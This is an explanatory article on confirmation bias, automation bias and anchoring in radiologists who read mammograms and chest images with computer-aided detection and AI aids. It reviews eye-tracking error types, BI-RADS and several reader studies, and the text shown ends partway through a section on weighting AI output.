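# Confirmation bias when radiologists read images with computer aids

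## How radiologists read images and what a computer aid shows them

Radiologists are doctors who examine X-rays, CT scans and other medical images and report what they find. Many now read with a computer aid, meaning any software that shows a reader its findings on an image. These aids reached breast screening in 1998 as computer-aided detection (CAD). They marked suspicious regions using image features that engineers designed by hand. Current aids use artificial intelligence (AI) that learns features from large collections of images.

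Every aid makes errors, such as leaving a tumour unmarked or marking normal tissue, and readers then tend to make the same errors. Researchers mostly call this tendency confirmation bias, automation bias or anchoring, and they disagree about how much it matters. Some think wrong output misleads readers who would have done better alone. Others think ignoring good output does more harm, and still others point to screening programmes that find more cancers with an aid than without one. All of these positions depend on assumptions about how a person reads an image.

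### How a reader searches an image

Radiologists take in a lot of an image before their eyes start to move. Harold Kundel, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his collaborator Calvin Nodine showed ten radiologists chest images for 200 milliseconds, roughly the length of a single glance. The radiologists still caught 70% of the abnormalities, compared with 97% when they had unlimited time (Kundel, 2007, *How To Minimize Perceptual Error and Maximize Expertise in Medical Imaging*). Limiting viewing time reduces detection more when the disease is subtle. In a similar experiment, readers caught 30% of subtle lung cancers in a quarter of a second and 74% with no time limit.

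Kundel infers that reading begins with a holistic impression of the whole image, which then guides the eyes. Practice seems to sharpen this impression. Specialists in mammograms (breast X-rays) moved their eyes straight to the cancer on about half of the images, while most trainees did so on 20%.

After forming a first impression, the reader scans the image. The eyes jump about four times a second, and researchers call each rest between jumps a fixation. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, use the term "useful field of view" for the area around a fixation in which a reader can do the task. For faint lung nodules, small round spots that may be cancers, Kundel's group put the radius of that area at 3.5 degrees, a little under two thumb-widths at arm's length. The radius changes with the size of the target and the clutter around it, so an eye tracker gives only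 a rough idea of how much of an image somebody has seen. Readers may know even less about what they have looked at. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, people who had just searched a scene recalled their own fixations no better than they guessed where somebody else would have looked.

Skilled radiologists search only part of an image. In one study of chest CT, radiologists searched on average 26% of the lung tissue, but that portion contained 75% of the nodules. Learning what to skip is part of expertise, so a radiologist who looks at less of an image when using an aid does not necessarily read it worse.

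Expectation also shapes what a reader sees. Kundel describes people who drew a puzzle picture of a cow's head before and after they learned what it showed. In the second drawing, they reorganised the same blotches into an animal. A patient's clinical history can influence a radiologist in much the same way, and Kundel cites studies in which the history helped, made no difference or did harm. A computer's mark is another piece of information of this kind.

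### Three ways to miss a visible lesion

A lesion is an area of abnormal tissue. Kundel, Nodine and a colleague recorded the eye movements of clinicians searching chest radiographs for nodules, and sorted the misses by how the reader had looked at the lesion. In a search error, the reader never looks at it. In a recognition error, the reader looks at it briefly and moves on. In a decision error, the reader looks at it for a long time, or comes back to it, and still dismisses it.

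Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019) explain the working rule for classifying missed nodules in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. A miss is a search error if no fixation fell within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, a recognition error if one did but lasted under 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if it lasted longer. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors, so the readers had looked at about 70% of the nodules they failed to report.

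A radiologist can look straight at an abnormality and not notice it. Wu and Wolfe report an extreme case in which researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla into a lung CT scan that 24 radiologists were searching for nodules. Twenty of them did not notice the gorilla, although their eyes rested on it for about a third of a second on average.

The 600-millisecond line is a convention. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, a review of errors in images with several targets, warns that a single cut-off may misclassify misses because different abnormalities take different times to recognise. The proportions of each type of error also come from nodules on chest radiographs, and they differ for other images. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, decision errors were relatively few when radiologists looked for lung cancer on CT. In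 breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, missed specks of calcium were split evenly between search and recognition errors, while missed masses were mostly recognition errors.

A computer aid's mark can correct a search error just by drawing the reader's eyes to the spot, but it can correct a decision error only by changing the reader's mind. Output with that much influence can also lead a reader to dismiss a correct suspicion.

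### What a computer aid displays

The oldest form of output is the mark, called a prompt in older papers, which is a symbol, box or outline on a region of the image. *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes the R2 ImageChecker M1000, then the market leader in mammography. Evaluators had reported that it marked up to 90% of cancers, but in one study it also placed about two marks on every case, so nearly all of its marks in a screening clinic would fall on normal tissue. The designers meant the marks to draw attention and left the judgement to the reader. According to the device's label, users should not dismiss a finding merely because it had no mark.

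Many current aids add a score, a number for how suspicious one region or the whole examination looks. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, 2026) describes the aid used in MASAI, a large randomised trial of breast screening. The aid marked suspicious regions and gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. The score also determined how many radiologists read the images: one for scores of 1 to 9, and two for a score of 10. A score of 10 does not mean that cancer is certain. A score is a probability only if its developers have calibrated it, which means making sure that about 20 in every 100 cases with a score of 20% have the disease.

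Other aids give a category, such as "normal" or "abnormal", or a suggested grade on the scale radiologists use. A heatmap colours the parts of the image that contributed most to the output. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment in radiography, showed its participants both a heatmap and a yes-or-no decision.

Readers can inspect the location of a false mark, but a missing mark or a low score for a whole examination does not direct them to any location.

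Aids also differ in when they show their output. In a second-reader display, the reader first reads the images unaided and then sees the output. This was the usual procedure for CAD, and marks in MASAI were shown in the same order. A concurrent display shows the output from the start, and an on-request display shows it only where the reader asks. Researchers disagree about how much the order affects errors.

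### The BI-RADS scale

In many experiments with mammograms, readers give a grade on BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System of the American College of Radiology (ACR). Each grade corresponds to a next step for the patient, and most also correspond to a likelihood of cancer. The grades below follow the ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025).

| Category | Meaning | Next step | Likelihood of cancer |
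|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | More imaging, or comparison with earlier mammograms | None given |
| 1 | Negative | Routine screening | Essentially 0% |
| 2 | Benign | Routine screening | Essentially 0% |
| 3 | Probably benign | Follow-up at six months, or continued surveillance | Above 0%, up to 2% |
| 4A | Low suspicion | Tissue diagnosis (biopsy) | Above 2%, up to 10% |
| 4B | Moderate suspicion | Biopsy | Above 10%, up to 50% |
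| 4C | High suspicion | Biopsy | Above 50%, below 95% |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | Biopsy | 95% or more |
| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | Treatment | None given |

Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026) note in *BI-RADS v2025* that the 2025 edition is the first major update since 2013 but kept the overall structure of the categories. So grades in older studies still mean roughly what they mean now. One clarification is that radiologists should assign a finding that already looks suspicious directly to category 4 or 5, rather than category 0.

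Some changes of grade affect the patient's care more than others. If a reader follows an aid from 4B to 4C, the estimated risk rises but the patient has a biopsy either way, whereas a change from 4A to 2 sends her back to routine screening instead of to a biopsy. An experiment that counts only exact matches with the correct grade treats both errors as equal.

### How researchers measure reading

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader calls abnormal, and specificity is the share of normal cases that the reader calls normal. In screening, calling a case abnormal usually leads to recall, which means the clinic asks the person back for further tests. Prevalence is the share of people examined who have the disease, and it is low in breast screening. Conti reports that MASAI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the aid and 5.1 without it.

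Kundel estimates that readers in cancer screening miss about 25% of the cancers recorded on the images and falsely report cancer in about 5% of normal people, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%. If 60 of 10,000 women screened have cancer, such a reader recalls 45 of them and misses 15. The reader also recalls 497 of the 9,940 women without cancer. About one in twelve of the 542 women recalled has cancer.

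Low prevalence makes experiments slow, so researchers mostly rely on reader studies, in which several readers judge the same set of cases with known outcomes. In one that Alberdi and colleagues analysed, 50 readers judged 180 cases, of which 60 were cancers. Such a test set is called enriched because it contains far more disease than readers see in practice. The reader from the example above would again recall 45 cancers but only six normal cases, so almost nine in ten recalls would be correct. This calculation keeps sensitivity and specificity the same, but readers may well lower their threshold for recall once they notice that cancer is common.

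Researchers also add extra cases in which the aid is wrong, because such cases are too rare for an experiment to wait for. An aid that marks 90% of cancers would leave six of the 60 unmarked, or about one examination in 1,700. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a widely cited study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms beside a suggested BI-RADS category. The researchers simulated the aid. Its first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. This design cleanly measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI. It doesn't measure how often an aid would mislead readers in a clinic, since few clinics would keep one that is wrong in 30% of cases.

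### Errors of omission and commission

The terms for errors that people make with a machine come from aviation research. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a study of a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Of the pilots with the automated checklist, 75% shut down the good engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist.

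Those pilots made an error of commission by following a wrong instruction. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Alberdi and colleagues apply both terms to reading mammograms. A reader commits an error of commission by recalling a woman for normal tissue that the aid marked, and an error of omission by failing to recall a woman because the aid did not mark her cancer. The aid's output counts as false-negative if it leaves the cancer unmarked, even if it marks other places on the image. In screening, an error of omission is usually more serious, although false recalls cause anxiety and needless biopsies.

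Both definitions require that the aid's output affected the reader's decision. But a reader may miss an unmarked cancer that nobody would have found, with or without the aid. To show that the output made a difference, researchers have to compare readings of the same cases with and without the output, or before and after it appears.

### Automation bias, confirmation bias and anchoring

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves, and so adopting its errors. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow behind the collarbone on a chest radiograph. Reading alone, the radiologist would have asked for a CT scan, but doesn't because the aid has labeled the radiograph normal.

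Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and weigh evidence in ways that favour a conclusion already in mind. For example, a computer aid marks a white patch at the base of the right lung and labels it pneumonia. The radiologist notices evidence that fits, such as the patch's hazy edge and the fever noted on the request form, but overlooks a damaged rib beside the patch that would suggest a tumour. The same could happen if the radiologist had thought of pneumonia first and the aid had agreed.

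Anchoring means that a final judgement stays too close to an initial value or opinion. For example, an aid might give a lung nodule a suspicion score of 20 out of 100 when the reader, working alone, would have given it 70. After comparing the image with last year's and seeing that the nodule has grown, the reader raises the score, but only to 40. The anchor can also be the reader's own first opinion. A reader who has already decided that an image is normal may barely change that judgement when the aid correctly marks an abnormality, and so make too little use of the aid.

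*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, who examine tissue under the microscope, makes a similar distinction. It treats automation bias and anchoring as undue reliance on a suggestion, and confirmation bias as selective processing of information. Real cases rarely fit neatly into one category. One of Conti's examples of anchoring, a radiologist who drops a worry about a spiky lesion because the AI gave it a low score, could equally be an example of automation bias.

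Definitions of automation bias differ in whether they describe an outcome or a mental process. Alberdi and colleagues use the term for situations in which people make more errors with a device than without it. In the older definition from aviation, which Jovchevski and colleagues quote, people use the machine's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Parasuraman and Manzey give attention the central role in their influential review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010).

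Most studies of radiologists measure how far readers go along with wrong output and call the result automation bias. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists read 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels with and without an aid, at least four weeks apart; half of the scans carried at least one false-positive finding. The radiography experiment with heatmaps compared accuracy before and after the AI feedback. Designs like these can establish that wrong output changed the answers, but not what the reader was thinking. Of two radiologists who pass over the same unmarked nodule, one may never have looked at it, while the other may have studied it, felt unsure and taken the missing mark as reassurance. A count of wrong answers cannot distinguish what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias, in which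 people do not consult the contrary evidence within their reach, from strong automation bias, in which they know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiologists in training graded mammograms, then reassessed them with AI output and gave reasons for any changes. Their reasons for changing a grade were split fairly evenly among three categories: the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, or the reason was other or unclear. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the AI.

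## The view that computer output leads readers into error

Four researchers at City University London, Eugenio Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini and Peter Ayton, made the most detailed early case that a computer aid can cause radiologists to miss cancers. Ayton is a psychologist, and the other three studied the reliability of computer systems. The four believed they were the first to report such an effect in radiology. Their evidence comes from CAD in British breast screening.

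### Reader and aid as one system

Reliability engineers study how the failure of one part affects a whole system. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2002) applies this approach to advisory software, treating the software and its user as a single system. In screening, the system's output is the decision whether to recall a woman.

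The aid serves as a backup for the reader, so it is useful only if it catches cancers that the reader misses. Suppose that a reader and an aid each miss a quarter of cancers. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same cancer in only about one case in 16. If they miss the same cancers, the aid adds nothing.

A computer aid can cause errors as well as prevent them, because readers may change their decisions in response to its output. An aid that leads readers to find ten extra cancers and miss ten others has the same average effect as one that everybody ignores. The City group therefore argued that researchers should examine the cases the aid got right separately from those it got wrong.

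### The British trial

The group's data came from a trial of the R2 ImageChecker. The UK's Health Technology Assessment programme funded the trial. *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005) describes its 50 readers: 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers who read mammograms and five breast clinicians. Each reader judged 180 cases twice, once with CAD and once without, in random order. Screening had detected 40 of the 60 cancers. The other 20 were interval cancers, found between screening rounds, that experts could see when they re-examined the earlier mammograms.

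CAD did not significantly change sensitivity or specificity. The researchers then ran a second study with 35 readers and cases chosen to favour CAD. Sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% and specificity from 86% to 87%, but neither change was statistically significant. Taylor and colleagues suggested that the aid made too many false marks and was poor at finding subtle cancers, and that its marks could not help readers decide what a finding meant.

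Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) reanalysed the first study in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* and disputed the interpretation that readers had simply ignored the marks. The table gives the share of wrong decisions they found.

| Cases | Wrong decisions without CAD | Wrong decisions with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the aid marked | 14.0% | 12.4% |
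| Cancers that the aid missed | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| All cancers | 24.7% | 24.2% |
| Normal cases with no marks | 15.5% | 9.7% |
| Normal cases with marks | 18.9% | 20.0% |
| All normal cases | 18.3% | 18.2% |

Only the fall in errors on unmarked normal cases was significant. The table also shows that the aid was a poor backup, because it tended to miss the same cancers as the readers. Without CAD, readers missed 57% of the cancers that the aid missed, compared with 14% of the others. If they had used every correct mark and ignored every error by the aid, they would still have missed 14.3% of cancers. That figure would have been about 6% if the readers' errors had been unrelated to the aid's.

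Readers often changed their minds between the two readings. With CAD, 220 decisions about cancers changed from wrong to right and 202 from right to wrong, so the average effect was tiny. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because radiologists don't always give the same answer twice. However, the direction of the changes depended on whether the aid had marked the cancer. When it had, 147 decisions improved and 113 got worse. When it hadn't, 73 improved and 89 got worse.

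This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the test treated every decision as independent even though the aid had missed only 15 cancers, so a few unusual mammograms could have had a large influence. A further test, which compared the change in difficulty from one cancer to the next, gave p = 0.045, so the evidence is fairly weak.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, later used the readers' paper reports to check which parts of each image they had marked as suspicious or worth noting. They analysed the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. With CAD, readers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to note a cancerous area that the aid had correctly marked, and 4.7 points less likely to note one it had not marked. False marks also made readers 4.9 points more likely to consider normal tissue suspicious.

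The best readers may have been among those CAD harmed. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) grouped readers by how well they distinguished cancers from normal cases without CAD. CAD raised the 44 weaker readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the six best readers' sensitivity on the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points.

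That second result comes from about 90 pairs of readings, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoffs after looking at the data. Readers picked for doing well once also tend to do less well the next time. The researchers doubt that this explains the drop, because the readers' overall ability was not significantly correlated with their sensitivity. Their finding is best treated as a hypothesis for other studies to test.

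### The 2004 experiments

The trial included too few cancers that the aid had missed to estimate well how readers handle them. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The aid had missed 20 of these cancers, placing no marks on nine and marking only the wrong places on the other eleven.

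Twenty readers from the earlier trial read the new cases with CAD. The researchers wanted them to treat the session like the earlier ones, so they made the new set resemble the old ones and did not mention that CAD would miss far more cancers this time.

The readers recalled only 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% with CAD in the trial. This surprised the researchers. The aid may have misled the readers, or the cancers may have been very hard to see. To find out, the researchers added an unplanned comparison group of 19 other readers, who judged the same cases without CAD and recalled 68% of the cancers. The table shows the share of correct decisions in each group.

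| Cases | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong places (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Normal cases with marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Normal cases with no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

The largest gap was on cancers with no marks, where readers with CAD were right less than half as often as readers without it. The differences were significant for both groups of missed cancers and for the unmarked normal cases.

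Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. Six senior readers from the second group looked at all 30 again, knowing where each cancer was. The researchers used their ratings to class six cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram, then repeated the analysis without them. Sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without it. The figures were 33% and 54% for cancers with no marks, and 55% and 67% for those with marks only in the wrong places. All the differences remained significant.

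The correction matters because a reader can recall a woman with cancer for the wrong reason. Alberdi and colleagues found in the trial's paper reports that about 13.5% of recalls for the less obvious cancers were for some other part of the image. A group that recalls more women will catch more invisible cancers by luck. But removing these cases also left only five cancers with no marks, so the most striking result of the experiment depends on very few mammograms.

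### Why a missing mark reassures

The absence of marks is evidence that a woman is healthy, despite the warning on the device's label, and a simple calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

Take the earlier example of 10,000 women screened, 60 of them with cancer, and an aid that leaves 10% of cancers without marks. Suppose it also leaves 27% of normal cases without marks, which is within the 23% to 41% range that Alberdi and colleagues give for the sets in the trial. The results would be as follows.

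| Aid's output | Women with cancer | Women without cancer | Risk of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 6 | 2,684 | 0.2% |
| At least one mark | 54 | 7,256 | 0.7% |
| All women | 60 | 9,940 | 0.6% |

A mark somewhere on the mammogram barely changes the risk of cancer, because most normal mammograms have one too, but the absence of marks lowers the risk by almost two-thirds. The real reduction could be larger, because the calculation assumes that mammograms with missed cancers have no marks, when some would have false marks elsewhere. Readers who see hundreds of mammograms with this aid could learn that unmarked ones are nearly always normal.

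In the 2004 test set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. Readers who relied on their experience in the clinic, or even in the earlier trial, would have been far too reassured by the absence of marks. Each set in that trial had only one or two unmarked cancers and 6 to 11 unmarked normal cases.

In *Automation bias in medical decision making*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) call the readers' strategy arguably rational for normal cases. In a later handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues object to the word "complacency" because it blames the user for what may be a fault in the tool. They add that telling readers to ignore missing marks could be "normatively incorrect", meaning that readers would be throwing away useful information.

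Under the assumptions above, a cancer is 0.37 times as likely as a normal case to have no marks (10% divided by 27%). By Bayes' rule, a reader who sees no marks should therefore multiply the odds of cancer by 0.37. A reader who thought the risk was 10% before seeing the output should lower it to about 4%, and one who thought it was 50% should lower it to about 27%. If both recall every patient with a risk above 5%, the first reader should no longer recall the patient, but the second still should.

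This calculation works only if the aid is equally likely to miss any cancer, but the aid in the British trial did worse on those that readers found hard. It marked only four of the 15 cancers that at least half the readers missed, according to Povyakalo and colleagues. A missing mark is therefore weaker evidence against cancer when a reader is worried about something faint. Giving it the usual weight works well for most women, but not for those whose cancers readers most need help finding.

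Relying on the absence of marks also has a benefit. In the 2004 experiments, readers with CAD wrongly recalled 6% of the unmarked normal cases, half the rate of readers without it. Suppose that a reader in the screening example would otherwise recall 5% of normal women, and that CAD halves this rate among those without marks. About 67 women would avoid unnecessary tests. If detection of the six unmarked cancers fell from 46% to 21%, as it did in the experiments, the reader would miss one or two more cancers. These numbers are very rough because CAD's effects were measured on an enriched test set rather than in a clinic, but they suggest a trade-off. Whether the habit is reasonable depends on how many avoided false recalls would justify one missed cancer.

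### Objections to the experiments

The most serious weakness of the 2004 comparison is that the researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, and could not have, because they planned the second group only after seeing the results of the first. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. Alberdi and colleagues reply that the groups were equivalent in experience and qualifications, and that using new readers prevented anyone from remembering the cases.

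The results give some reason to doubt that the groups were alike. Readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every category, including women whose cancers the aid had correctly marked, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. But the gap was 9 points for correctly marked cancers and 25 points for cancers with no marks, or 21 points after the researchers removed cancers that were probably invisible. A general reluctance to recall could explain part of the effect but probably not all of it.

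Studies that test the same readers with and without an aid avoid this problem. One was the analysis of the trial's paper reports, which found a much smaller drop of 4.7 points for unmarked cancerous areas. In another, by Taplin and colleagues, 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms both ways. For cancers diagnosed within a year, sensitivity on unmarked lesions fell from 37.4% without CAD to 30.1% with it, according to the medical news site Patient Care. Sensitivity on marked lesions hardly changed, from 82.7% to 83.1%.

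Zheng and colleagues had seven radiologists read mammograms with no marks and with four sets of marks that differed in accuracy. As Alberdi and colleagues describe in their chapter, less accurate marks led the radiologists to miss more cancers in unmarked areas. Together, these studies make it likely that the effect is real, but the 25-point gap from 2004 probably overestimates its size.

Critics can also object that the aid's error rate was unrealistic. It missed two-thirds of the cancers in the 2004 set, compared with about a quarter in the trial and as few as 10% in an earlier evaluation. The readers did not know about the change, and many did not notice it. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the aid had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful than in the trial because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

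Alberdi and colleagues answer that a warning would have changed the behaviour they wanted to measure. They also point out that both groups saw the same unusually high number of cancers, so the high number alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups. But they accept that the readers' expectations of the aid may have affected the results, and that the effect could be a product of the experiment. They claim that they found a way CAD could cause harm, and that other researchers should look for it in clinics.

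Clinical practice differs from the trial in other ways too. In their 2005 reanalysis, Alberdi and colleagues note that screening readers can consult earlier mammograms and medical records, and that in Britain two people usually read each case, so the second may catch a cancer the first has dismissed. Readers also have more time to learn the aid's weaknesses, although the researchers warn in their chapter that with experience people learn to trust the absence of marks as well as to expect errors.

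The 2004 experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often CAD causes a missed cancer in a clinic. They are better evidence that readers may use an aid in ways its designers did not intend, and that reporting only a trial's averages can hide this.

### A later test with chest radiographs

*Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports a more direct test, done in Seoul in 2021, of how an aid's accuracy affects its users. Twenty chest radiologists and 10 trainees first read 120 chest radiographs without AI. Half of the images were from patients with lung cancer. The researchers then divided the readers into two groups with equal performance, and both groups read the images again, one with a more accurate AI model and the other with a less accurate one. The readers did not know that there were two models.

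The less accurate model was trained on only a tenth of the data. According to *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, it detected 50% of the nodules of intermediate difficulty, while the better model detected 93%. Of the hardest nodules, the less accurate model detected 25% and the better one 46%. So even the better model was least reliable where readers were most likely to need help, as CAD had been in the British trial.

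With the better model, readers' sensitivity for individual cancers rose from 53% to 63% and their specificity from 88% to 94%. The other group did not improve on either measure, and its area under the ROC curve (a measure of overall accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) stayed at 0.75.

Yet Lee and colleagues found that readers in the second group, who used the weaker model, still changed their original answer to follow the AI's suggestion in 229 of 386 cases (59%). With the better model, the figure was 67%, so readers seem to have sensed some difference in quality. As in the British trial, the second group's average stayed the same even though readers changed many of their decisions.

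In one case described in the press release, a radiologist with 17 years of experience correctly marked a 3 cm mass in the right lung as cancer, then changed the answer to normal after the weaker model classified the image as normal. In another case, a radiologist with 16 years of experience missed a 6.8 cm cancer until seeing the better model's output.

The experiment supports the City group's view that wrong output can override a correct judgement. It also supports the simple remedy of using a better aid. Chang Min Park, one of the researchers, concluded that AI helps radiologists only when it performs at least as well as they do. The models date from 2021, so the results are a poor guide to the accuracy of current aids.

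Other experiments, using different kinds of image, have also found that people follow wrong AI output. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of even very experienced mammogram readers. Kim and colleagues found that false-positive AI output made readers more suspicious of normal blood vessels in the brain.

*Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), a pilot study using chest radiographs, found that displaying the aid's output changed how long radiologists took to read an image, how long they looked at lesions and how much of the lungs their gaze covered.

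## The view that readers make too little use of computer output

Radiologists also make errors by dismissing correct output. Some researchers think this is the bigger problem, since an aid is of little use to readers who discount it. Three economists, Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Tobias Salz, and Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, make the fullest argument for this view. They ran a large experiment on chest X-rays to measure how much weight radiologists give AI output and how much they should give it. Evidence that readers dismiss correct output goes back further, to CAD.

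### Correct marks that readers dismissed

*Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012) reports a study in which eight radiologists read 300 mammographic examinations with and without CAD. Other radiologists had originally passed all 300 as normal, but 66 of the women had cancer. With CAD, the eight readers' sensitivity rose by 9.9% and their recall rate by 12.1%. Sensitivity could have risen much further, because on average the readers ignored 71% of the correct marks.

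Results were similar for chest radiographs. In *Computer-aided detection of lung cancer on chest radiographs* (2010), de Hoop, De Boo and colleagues tested four trainees and two experienced radiologists on images from a lung screening trial. The images showed 46 people with 49 cancers that CT had detected, and 65 people without nodules. CAD did not clearly improve the readers' performance. According to Ridley's *Chest x-ray CAD fails to boost observer performance* (2009), de Hoop told a conference that the readers had rejected most of the correct marks and could not tell correct marks from false ones.

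Earlier results for CAD looked more promising. *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* cites two studies in which CAD correctly marked 35% and 47% of the lung tumours that radiologists had missed in their original reports. Those studies only compared the marks with old reports, and did not test whether a radiologist who saw the marks would have believed them.

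Readers had good reason to be sceptical. Nishikawa told Yeager (2012, *In CAD We Trust?*) that a radiologist may miss one cancer in every 1,000 women screened. For those 1,000 women, CAD made about 2,000 false marks and at most one that would reveal the missed cancer. A reader who dismissed every mark on tissue that had looked normal would almost always be right. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of CAD marks, and most of those rejections must have been correct.

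The 71% figure is hard to interpret because missed cancers were more than 200 times as common in Nishikawa's test set as in his example from the clinic. Readers who brought their usual habits to the experiment would have been far too dismissive of the computer's output. The 2004 experiments by Alberdi and colleagues had the same weakness, but there it made readers look too trusting.

Readers seem more willing to accept output from newer aids. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use for interpretation*, readers of chest radiographs accepted the aid's correct output for 78 of the 117 lesions they had missed (67%). They accepted it for 74% of the distinct lesions but only 55% of the obscure ones. The images and diseases differ from Nishikawa's, so the 67% is only loosely comparable with Nishikawa's figure.

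Counting dismissed marks cannot show that readers are too sceptical, because the right amount of trust depends on how often the output is correct and on what the reader already knows about the patient. Agarwal and his co-authors designed their experiment to measure both.

### The chest X-ray experiment

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They first released the paper in 2023 and published the latest revision in August 2026.

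The radiologists saw the X-ray in all four conditions. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's output, a probability for each of several findings, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). For each finding, the radiologists used a slider to report how likely it was, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings. One is airspace opacity, a white area where fluid, pus or blood may have filled part of the lung, and the other is any abnormality of the heart or the central part of the chest.

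The experiment had three designs, because each way of comparing aided and unaided reading has a flaw:

- In the first, 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in every condition, and never saw the same patient twice. Memory could not affect the results, but the researchers could not compare a radiologist's aided and unaided opinions of one patient.
- In the second, 33 radiologists in Vietnam read 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart.
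- In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then read them again with it. Nobody could remember AI output they had not yet seen, but a second look might help by itself.

The researchers decided which answers were right by asking five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, to judge every case with the history available. They counted a finding as present if the average of the radiologists' probabilities was above 50%.

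By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.85, and a statistical formula that combined its output with a radiologist's unaided opinion reached 0.88. The two together therefore contained more information than either alone, so radiologists could have become more accurate by using the AI's output.

Without AI, the average gap between a radiologist's stated probability and the panel's verdict (counted as 0% or 100%) was about 23 percentage points. Seeing the AI's output left that gap essentially unchanged, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced it by 4%. The radiologists had not ignored the AI, because their answers moved about 18% closer to its output, and they took about 4% longer per patient with it.

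The average combines effects in opposite directions. When the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%, seeing the output brought radiologists' assessments closer to the panel's. When the AI's prediction was uncertain, with a probability in the middle of the range, seeing it made their assessments worse. The output also improved the assessments of radiologists who had been unsure on their own and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that a finding was absent.

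Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data using all 15 findings for which the AI gave output, and counted only whether each radiologist fell on the same side of 50% as the panel. Agreement was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, so AI removed about one error in twenty. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from AI. Yu and colleagues had found in an earlier analysis that unaided performance alone did not reliably predict who would benefit.

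### How much weight the output deserves

Agarwal and colleagues describe what readers do with a formula that generalises Bayes' rule:

log (final odds) = *b* × log (likelihood ratio of the AI output) + *d* × log (reader's own odds)

Odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the AI gives this output when the finding is present as when it is absent. The weight *b* describes how strongly the reader responds to the AI, and *d* describes how strongly they respond to their own opinion. If both weights equal 1 and the reader uses the correct likelihood ratio, the formula is Bayes' rule.

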